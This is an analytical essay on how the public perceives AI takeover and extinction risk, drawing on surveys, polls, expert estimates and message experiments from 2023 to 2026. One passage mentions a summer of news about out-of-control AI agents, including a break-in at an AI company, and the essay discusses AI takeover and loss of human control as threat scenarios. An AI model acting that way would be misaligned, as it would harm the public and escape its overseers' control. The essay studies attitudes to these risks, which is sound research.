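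The risk ratings are a better test, since risk normally includes how likely the harm is. They were also nearly unrelated to expected likelihood (correlation 0.15, not statistically significant). For example, the public thought it likely that criminals would misuse AI (+68) and unlikely that AI would administer justice (−29), yet rated the two almost equally risky (+68 and +65).

That is suggestive, but it does not establish neglect either. An unlikely development can be as risky as a likely one if it would do more harm, and the statements differed in both likelihood and harm. Some people may also have rated the risk as if the development had already happened. The experts' risk ratings were no more closely related to likelihood than the public's, with a correlation of 0.04, so any neglect is not limited to laypeople.

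Among experts, the overall evaluation did correlate with likelihood, at 0.27, meaning that experts tended to think the developments they liked were more likely. This does not show that they gave proper weight to probability. With only 71 statements, it is also unclear whether the experts' correlation really differed from the public's.

The public's rating of human extinction is hard to explain by simple probability neglect. If people had considered only how bad each outcome was, they should have rated "destroys humanity" worst, but they ranked it 28th for risk, below AI writing news on its own. It was the 12th most negative statement overall, rated slightly less negatively than AI reducing our need for personal relationships. The experts rated it second worst, after criminal misuse.

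Many laypeople may not have taken the statement seriously, or may have let its improbability soften their answer, which would be the opposite of probability neglect. The median respondent finished the survey in 9.8 minutes, which allows less than eight seconds for each rating. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured quick reactions rather than careful assessments.

### Loss of control among other worries about AI

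Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an American study by the website Clearer Thinking. In October 2025, 403 people rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Autonomous weapons ranked sixth, ceding more and more control to AI seventh, and superintelligence 13th.

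The study defines superintelligence as an AI that drastically surpasses humans in every domain and gains the power to shape civilization, potentially in harmful ways, which is close to a takeover. Ceding control, the possibility that AI systems will gradually come to make more of the decisions, ranked higher than this more dramatic loss of control.

The difference in rank overstates the difference in concern. The top three concerns stood out fairly clearly, but many of those below them were too close to rank reliably. On average, people were at least "somewhat concerned" about everything except the suffering of AI systems themselves. People who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the others (the average correlation was 0.48), so their answers about superintelligence probably largely reflected how they felt about AI in general.

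The three leading concerns are all things people already do with AI's help, which fits the availability heuristic. But people also often see low-quality AI content, which ranked 14th, just below superintelligence. Easily recalled examples are evidently not enough to make people worry about something they regard as a nuisance.

The study also tested whether more detail would raise concern. About half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each problem. The others also read a longer description with examples, which for superintelligence included a billion cooperating AIs and the possible end of all life on Earth. Average concern across the 16 problems was only 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Perhaps people had already made up their minds, since 74% said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI. A few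 paragraphs of text are also less vivid than a film or a real event.

### Takeover and capability jump compared

The table below has separate entries for the two scenarios. "Measured" means that survey respondents rated the scenario or something close to it. "Inferred" means that the entry follows from what the scenario involves or from reactions to other hazards. No entry measures how much attention either scenario gets.

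| Feature | AI takeover | Capability jump |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | Measured on a related statement: fairly high, with loss of control at +57 for risk and −46 overall | Measured on a related statement: lower, with self-optimization at +43 for risk but −10 overall |
| Unfamiliarity | Inferred: high, since nobody has lived through one | Unknown: people see AI improve, but may or may not find a sudden rise strange |
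| Vivid image | Inferred: strong, though mostly from fiction | Inferred: weak, since the obvious picture is a rising line on a graph |
| Precedent | Inferred: none for the event itself | Inferred: partial, from recent rapid progress |
| Blameable agent | Inferred: present, because identifiable companies build the systems | Inferred: present, but many people may see a jump as an achievement |
| Date and place | Inferred: neither | Inferred: no date known in advance, and no particular place at risk |
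| Personal exposure | Inferred: everyone is exposed, but nobody in particular | Measured for jobs: people expected AI to destroy many jobs (+46) but not to threaten their own careers (−18) |

The dread entries are the closest to direct evidence, but even they use ratings of risk and overall value instead of the classic dread scale. The rating of +57 for losing control of AI cannot be compared with the 5.3 out of 7 that nuclear power scored for dread in Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, because the scales, wording and respondents all differed.

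Unfamiliarity probably matters least, whatever the scores would be, because in earlier surveys it added little to perceived risk once other features were taken into account.

Fiction gives the takeover scenario an image that most rare catastrophes lack. A film about killer robots could plausibly affect people as *The Day After Tomorrow* affected British audiences, making them fear a takeover more but think it less likely.

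An AI takeover resembles nuclear waste more than radon because there would be someone to blame: people would be creating the danger and could be told to stop. Capability jumps also come from AI companies, but a company that releases a much better product is usually doing what its customers want.

Neither scenario has a specific date, whereas astronomers could give one for the possible impact of asteroid 2024 YR4. Forecasters publish estimates of when AI will reach various levels of ability, but they disagree by many years and often revise them. People also can't look up whether a takeover would affect their city.

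People also seem to regard the dangers of AI as falling mainly on others. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and 35% about its effects on their own lives. While 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. The German answers about jobs show a similar gap, though a modest part of it is reasonable because 22.5% of those respondents had retired. A takeover would affect everyone, but people used to thinking of AI as a problem for others may not picture it that way.

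### Why fast growth is hard to notice

A capability jump, in which AI becomes much more able within a few months, injures nobody by itself. To fear one, a person has to imagine it leading to a harm such as mass unemployment, misuse or a takeover. Each of these outcomes is open to doubt, and someone who enjoys using AI may never imagine any of them.

Another obstacle is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant multiple. Suppose AI systems can now complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the length of task they can complete doubles every four months. Someone who sees it rise from one hour to two may expect it to gain another hour every four months.

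| Time from now | With steady doubling | With a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 10 hours |

After three years, the straight-line guess is too low by a factor of about 50. Half of the final figure comes from the last four months. A person who would worry only once AI could do a month's work, or about 160 hours, would see no reason to worry for about 29 months. Less than seven months after that, AI could do three months' work.

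A capability jump could be faster still if AI speeds up AI research, because each doubling might then take less time than the one before. If each took 20% less time than the last, the same rise from one hour to 512 would take about 17 months instead of 36. People who underestimate steady doubling would probably underestimate this growth even more.

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated the bias in their 1975 paper *Misperception of exponential growth*. They showed people an index of pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. If the growth continued, the index would reach about 22,000. The great majority guessed less than half of that.

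The bias also affects decisions outside the laboratory. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found in 2009 that American households more prone to it borrowed more and saved less. In experiments early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans tended to think the virus spread linearly, and that explaining the mistake made people more supportive of social distancing. However, the virus was already killing people, so those who corrected their estimates knew what harm faster spread would cause, whereas a corrected estimate of AI's abilities does not correspond to a known harm.

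The bias may not explain much about attitudes to AI. Participants in these experiments usually saw a series of numbers or knew what was growing, whereas AI ability has no agreed unit that people can follow in the news. They may judge it from a few striking stories or from whether a chatbot helped them last week. In the German ratings, the public thought AI less likely than the experts did to gain many specific abilities, such as making medical diagnoses (+47 against the experts' +79) and teaching students (+24 against +67). But it thought AI more likely to learn faster than humans (+61 against +42) and to become more intelligent than them (+18 against −6). These last two statements were about what AI will be like in ten years, not how fast it will get there, so the ratings don't rule the bias out, but they do count against the idea that people simply fail to imagine very capable AI.

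### Whether the leaps of 2026 are a precedent

The best argument that a capability jump can hold attention is that the public has now seen something like one. In 2026 AI made leaps that anyone who followed the news could notice, most obviously in mathematics. Because people can now remember an example instead of having to imagine one, the availability heuristic should make another jump seem more likely.

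Past cases such as the Chelyabinsk meteor suggest that an event smaller than the feared catastrophe can serve as a precedent, and on Slovic's account of signals it need not do much harm. The closest parallel is perhaps the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, which hurt nobody but led to a burst of American spending on science and space, although historians disagree about how alarmed ordinary people were.

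A rival with nuclear weapons launched Sputnik, and it was easy to see that the same kind of rocket might carry a bomb. Most people see no such obvious threat in a mathematical proof by an AI. Floods and terrorist attacks changed behaviour because they had victims. A leap in AI ability mostly leads to announcements from companies presenting it as an achievement, and the first people to feel its effects may be specialists such as mathematicians.

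The German ratings give another reason for caution. The public already expected AI to learn faster than humans and was close to neutral about it, so further proof that it does may not frighten people much. Across the statements, people did not tend to rate the developments they thought more likely as worse. But this only compares different statements, and a person who becomes convinced that a particular danger is real may well care about it more.

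Neither survey can settle the matter, since Brauner and colleagues published their first results in 2024 and Clearer Thinking collected its data in October 2025. Repeating both would help. If people see the leaps as a precedent for danger, superintelligence should have risen from 13th place relative to concerns such as misinformation, and ratings of self-optimizing AI should have become more negative. If people are only more impressed, the likelihood ratings should have risen while the others stayed much the same. I would guess that the leaps did more to make rapid progress believable than to make takeover believable, because they showed what AI can do but didn't show people losing control of it.

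## Opinion polls on AI and human extinction

Several polls ask whether AI could wipe out humanity, which brings them closer to the takeover scenario than most rating surveys. Poll results can look contradictory. In September 2026 nearly three quarters of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, yet after the midterm elections in November only 1% of voters in one poll said AI had driven their vote.

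Polls on AI and human extinction measure four things: how concerned people say they are when asked, whether they mention AI unprompted, how probable they think extinction is, and how much priority they give AI among other issues. A nurse who has barely thought about AI might, without contradicting herself, say that she is concerned, guess that the chance of extinction is 5%, and vote based on grocery prices.

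Extinction also differs from AI takeover. AI systems could take control and leave people alive, or people could use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone.

### Concern when a pollster raises the subject

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The question was about what AI could "potentially" do, so even someone who put the chance at 1% might reasonably be concerned, given what is at stake. The 73% total is therefore not evidence that people ignore probability.

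When the pollsters asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In the German ratings, criminal misuse also scored worse than loss of control. But people who worry more about misuse can still worry about autonomous AI. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

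Respondents to a mid-September *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults described the risk in words. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% thought it very small or nonexistent. These words have no fixed meaning, so one person may call a 1% risk of extinction "significant" because the outcome is so bad, while another may reserve the word for a 30% risk. Some of the 17% may also have meant that AI will almost certainly be capable of destroying humanity, not that it will do so.

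Concern about AI ending humanity has grown since 2023 among American liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups saw the same progress in AI, so that progress alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. President Trump has played down the danger, and people often take their cue from politicians they support.

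The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The two groups were equally likely to answer "almost certain". The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

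### Extinction risks that people name themselves

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, polls Americans to find out how many think of AI unprompted as an extinction risk. It asks them to list the three events they consider most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and counts anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk. According to the group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

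The samples were small, about 300 people each, and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Its users are not a random sample of Americans, and even with a random sample of that size, the 34% would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The author also admits that some participants did not take the questions seriously, and does not find the 34% very meaningful by itself.

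The rise is more informative than the level because the method stayed the same. The increase from 24% to 34% is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. The evidence is weaker for the group's view that awareness is growing faster than before. The share rose by 9 points in the 20 months to December 2025 and by 10 points in the next eight months. But given sampling error, the latest rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points, which includes the nearly 4 points that growth at the earlier pace would have added.

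Naming AI also doesn't mean that someone expects it to kill everyone, because even people who think extinction is almost impossible are asked to name three possible causes.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 1,452 British adults a similar question in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. It compared the results with those of a 2023 YouGov poll in which people chose up to three causes from a list.

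| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people filled in all three blanks but picked only about two items from the list, so one would expect each cause to be written in more often than it was picked. Nuclear war was not, probably because many people wrote just "war", which Rethink Priorities counted separately. AI was written in only about half as often as it was picked. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find extinction from AI plausible once someone mentions it but not think of it themselves, or may think of it but fear looking silly.

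People named cosmic events almost three times as often as AI. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet and one in ten from AI. His definition includes extinction and any collapse or loss of control from which humanity could never recover, and this breadth matters most for the AI figure. Others dispute his figure for AI, but hardly anyone who studies these risks would rank asteroids higher. The availability heuristic probably explains some of the poll answers, since people have seen craters and films about asteroids.

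### Percentages, odds and expert estimates

In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, Americans estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. If ten people answered 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 50 and 80%, for example, the most common answer would be 1%, the median 15%, and the mean almost 25%. No single figure describes such a group, just as the split in bids for insurance could not be seen from the average.

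Some high answers may not reflect beliefs about probability. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that people often write "50%" to mean that they have no idea. Percentages are also awkward for very small chances. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million would have to write 0.0001%, and many people will write 1% instead.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested how much the answer format affects people's estimates. Its research director, Ezra Karger, has described an experiment in which some members of the public gave a percentage, while others gave odds of "1 in X" after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 2% in the first group, about 600,000 times the second group's median of about 1 in 30 million.

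Neither format shows what people believe. The examples may have pulled answers down, much as whole percentages push them up. Kunreuther and colleagues recommended comparisons with familiar risks to help people judge small probabilities, but here the comparisons seem to have determined much of the answer. Most people probably have no settled estimate, which makes probability neglect very hard to detect in polls about AI, because a researcher needs to know what probability someone believes before deciding that they have ignored it.

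Experts' answers also depend on wording. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. The medians are therefore inconsistent, though individual researchers may not have been, because different people answered the two questions.

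Forecasters have given lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events over a year or two. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The experts gave an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. This is a reason to trust their extinction estimates less, though it does not show that those estimates are too low, since a very capable AI need not be a deadly one.

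All of these surveys predate the advances of 2026. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a more recent estimate from Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. This is one person's estimate, and because Hubinger works on AI safety, he is more likely than most researchers to think the danger is large.

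Because these estimates cover different periods, the table converts them to yearly chances, assuming the danger is the same every year. This assumption is unrealistic for AI, but it allows a comparison with floods.

| Source | Estimate | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% within ten years | over 1 in 95 |
| US public, median (Rethink Priorities) | about 15% by 2100 | about 1 in 470 |
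| AI researchers, 2023, including severe loss of power | 5%, taken here as over 100 years | about 1 in 1,950 |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | about 1 in 2,600 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | about 1 in 20,000 |

"Low-probability" fairly describes the superforecasters' estimate and, year by year, most of the others. It does not fit Hubinger's, which implies about the same yearly chance as a flood at the edge of an official high-risk zone. Over a lifetime, the label is misleading for most of these figures. The asteroid 2024 YR4 made headlines when its chance of hitting Earth was put at 3.1%, and it threatened at most a city. It is more accurate to call extinction from AI a catastrophe of disputed probability, which most experts think is less likely than not.

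### AI among other political issues

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also said it about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. People can rate any number of goals as important, so a pollster has to make them choose between goals to measure priority.

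The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

These three figures imply that voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% did so without prioritizing AI, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and prioritized AI, which is about 7% of those who expected extinction. The other 4% who prioritized AI came from the 73% who did not expect extinction, which is about 5% of that group. Most voters who prioritized AI must therefore have had other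 reasons, such as jobs. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but not enough to hide a large difference.

AI also ranked low during the autumn campaign, coming 11th of 16 issues in a Pew Research Center poll reported by Xinhua's 黄 (2026) in *美国中期选举*. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led in a Gallup poll. On election day, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

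The 1% figure comes from the polling firm Cygnal, whose founder said AI was the least common answer when voters explained what had driven their vote (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The difference between this figure and the 6% from June does not show that interest fell, because the questions differed. An issue can be among someone's top two without deciding their vote, especially if the candidates seem equally good or bad on it. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

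Voters did act on AI when it was on the ballot. Mills reports that opponents of data centres, the large computer facilities that run AI, won 40 of 41 local contests. In a national panel, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Opposition was 72% in a separate poll cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

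A data centre has several of the features that seemed to attract attention in other cases. It has an address, a company to blame and neighbours who expect noise or higher electricity bills, and a council or voters can stop it. Ben Green of the University of Michigan, quoted by 黄, says people are interested in data centres because they can see and feel the effects. But the results are weaker evidence about salience than they look, because a ballot measure raises the subject much as a pollster's question does. They also don't show that voters were thinking about extinction.

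### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, people inside the AI industry warned publicly that the technology might kill everyone. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", according to Landymore. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed the proposal.

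In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, though people tend to overstate how much news they follow. About half of the respondents to the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in these leaders. People may find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's business interests.

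Opinion of AI in general barely changed. Lange reports that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. If both polls had about 1,300 respondents, chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March.

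Neither question was about extinction, so fear of extinction could have risen without affecting the answers. The 27% who thought extinction likely in June is hard to compare with the 37% who called the risk significant or almost certain in September, because the wording was different and *The Argument* polled registered voters while *Politico* polled all adults. YouGov asked a comparable question in 2023, but that is too early to isolate the effect of one month.

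Unprompted mentions of AI rose before the warnings, since the Existential Risk Observatory's figure of 34% dates from August. The poll's author suspects the causes were faster progress in AI and a summer of news about out-of-control AI agents, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Events may therefore have done more than the warnings to make people think of AI as a threat to humanity, although no poll has separated their effects.

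A stronger test would have asked the same people the same extinction question in early September, late September and months later. Annenberg questioned a panel of 1,241 people in both spring and summer, so it could establish that their opposition to local data centres had grown while their view of AI's effect on the country had not clearly changed. Even with a panel, it would be hard to separate the effect of Amodei's essay from that of other AI news in the same weeks.

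### Why high concern goes with low priority

People may be neglecting the risk, but in a different way from the probability neglect seen in panics. The 27% of voters who told *The Argument* that extinction was likely were, if they meant what they said, failing to act on a probability they had already accepted. A threshold of concern can't explain this, since no sensible threshold would exclude a likely extinction. Jain and a colleague think the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives, and the colleague fears that only a crisis will change this.

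Another possibility is that many respondents didn't mean it. People often give pollsters opinions they formed on the spot. In a survey of the Cincinnati area published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third of people offered a view on it. The effect of question format on estimates of extinction suggests that many opinions about AI are also weakly held. In the Annenberg panel, a person's answers about AI's effect on the country correlated at only 0.64 over about four months, although some of those people must have really changed their minds. In the Clearer Thinking study, people expressed some concern about almost every AI problem on the list.

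Polite agreement with the pollster can't explain why more people now name AI without prompting. It is also a poor explanation for the 33% who told Quinnipiac that they worried more about autonomous AI than about human misuse, since they could as easily have picked the other answer.

People might also give AI a low priority because they think nothing can be done. At a *Newsweek* webinar that Mills describes, an adviser to Democratic campaigns said that voters "felt like the world was spinning faster" and less in their control. Yet many people support remedies. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 48% in the *Politico* poll wanted to pause development. Someone can support a law while doubting that it will pass or work, so supporters may still feel resigned. Pollsters could test for this by asking people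 who expect extinction whether any government could prevent it.

Giving AI a low priority may also be reasonable. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% over a century, sees no difference between the parties on AI and is struggling to pay the rent has good grounds to vote on the economy. This argument is less convincing for people who think extinction is likely, unless they expect it to be very far off. Shallow opinions and the lack of a clear political choice probably explain more of the gap than neglect or despair does. The best evidence for shallow opinions is that people who called extinction likely were hardly more inclined than other voters to make AI a priority.

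## Experiments with messages about AI catastrophe

Polls can't show what would make AI a priority for people who think extinction is likely. To find out, researchers have shown people messages about AI and recorded their responses. The most informative studies assign the messages at random, so a difference between groups must come from the message or from chance.

### Doom headlines and present harms

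Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The second experiment included 1,500 people in Britain, and all the other participants were American.

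Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

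The doom headlines made people somewhat readier to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, which is what would happen if about one reader in four moved up a single point. The same headlines had these effects on ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of doom headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
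|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

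Only the drop of 0.42 looks like distraction, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so three or four results would probably have passed the usual significance test before correction even if the headlines had no effect. Their conclusion that doom headlines don't crowd out concern about present harms therefore seems sound, at least for the concern people report when asked about each harm.

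A person can rate one harm highly without rating another lower, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but notes that they leave open what happens to research funding and regulators' attention.

Respondents in the third experiment thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about equally. This looks like the reverse of probability neglect, because respondents distinguished the harms by likelihood but hardly by severity. The impact scale stopped at 10, which may be too low to show how much worse extinction would be than biased software.

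It is less clear whether the headlines made a catastrophe seem more probable. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a higher rating could mean that respondents thought the problem was more likely to happen or just that they thought AI was more powerful. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but all the effects on perceived existential risk that they describe in the article come from the capability question.

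### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare 18 messages about AI (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

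Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. According to the abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method can only rank messages against one another. If a message about jobs would lead 30 people in 1,000 to write to their representative, it would rank above a message about extinction whether that message would lead 25 people to write or none. Because everyone received a message, the test also can't show that any of them works better than sending no message.

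The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, but respondents did neither. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

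Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, in which a person says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Different extinction messages might have done better too.

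Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons for the poor result on extinction, one of which is exponential growth bias. Another is that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. But people evidently don't turn away from every reminder of death. The theme of weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. The theme of children reminded focus groups of two teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots, and internet searches about AI and suicide surged in August 2025 after news of one of these deaths.

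The third reason is that nobody can relate an AI takeover to personal experience. This fits the success of the messages about jobs and children better, though not perfectly. People without children ranked the children's messages second, and some of the strongest responses to both themes came from people over 65 with adult children, few of whom were likely to be worried about their own careers. They may have been thinking of their families. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these explanations in the case of AI.

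In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested personal relevance more directly, though not for AI takeover. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about how an event would unfold in their own lives. One experiment, with 894 people, used a cyberattack on satellites, and the other, with 1,007, used a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to training grants. Comparison groups read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

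Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.38 standard deviations for satellites and 0.36 for science funding. Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but 0.16 for science funding. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the effect on support for science funding was not significant. The satellite experiment used more questions to measure support, which may explain part of the difference. Giving people a personal reference point seems to make a risk feel closer quite reliably, but it doesn't always increase their support for action.

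The team behind the message test work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to demand stricter rules, and hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will also protect against catastrophe, so they have no obvious reason to make extinction look unimportant. However, a survey in June 2025 had already led Seismic to favour jobs and relationships as themes. The team kept all 18 messages similar in length, but a campaigner who believed in the extinction message might have written a better version of it.

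### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for people who warn about extinction. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then asked him questions and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

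Eighty-nine people answered an anonymous survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50% to 70%. For this question, they had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone who expected governments to step in could have put the overall risk lower.

The 20-point rise in the median overstates the change, since the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers in order, so if 44 people had already chosen a range above 60%, one more person moving up could have raised it from 50% to 70%.

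The audience was also unusual. About 180 people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before anyone spoke, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question without the assumption about companies. At the start, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A talk that persuades people who came to hear it might bore or annoy a random group. The results also omit half of those present, including anyone who left early because they were unimpressed.

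Even for this audience, the arguments may not have caused the whole change. After listening to a speaker for an hour, some people may give the answer they think is expected, although anonymity reduces that pressure. Others may change their answer just because they have thought about the question for longer. Without a control group that heard a talk on something else and answered the same questions twice, Kestin and Soares cannot tell how many of the 29 would have changed their answers anyway.

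In the main round of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal test by the research group AI Impacts, about 500 Americans estimated the risk from AI, read one of eleven arguments and estimated the risk again. One argument was a placebo. The survey introduced it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, and two of the real arguments did less than the placebo to raise estimates. Over the whole round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

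The rankings are not reliable because there were only about 45 people per argument. Still, the argument closest to a capability jump, which was about the speed of change, was among those that raised estimates most. Arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents, which are closer to takeover, ranked below it.

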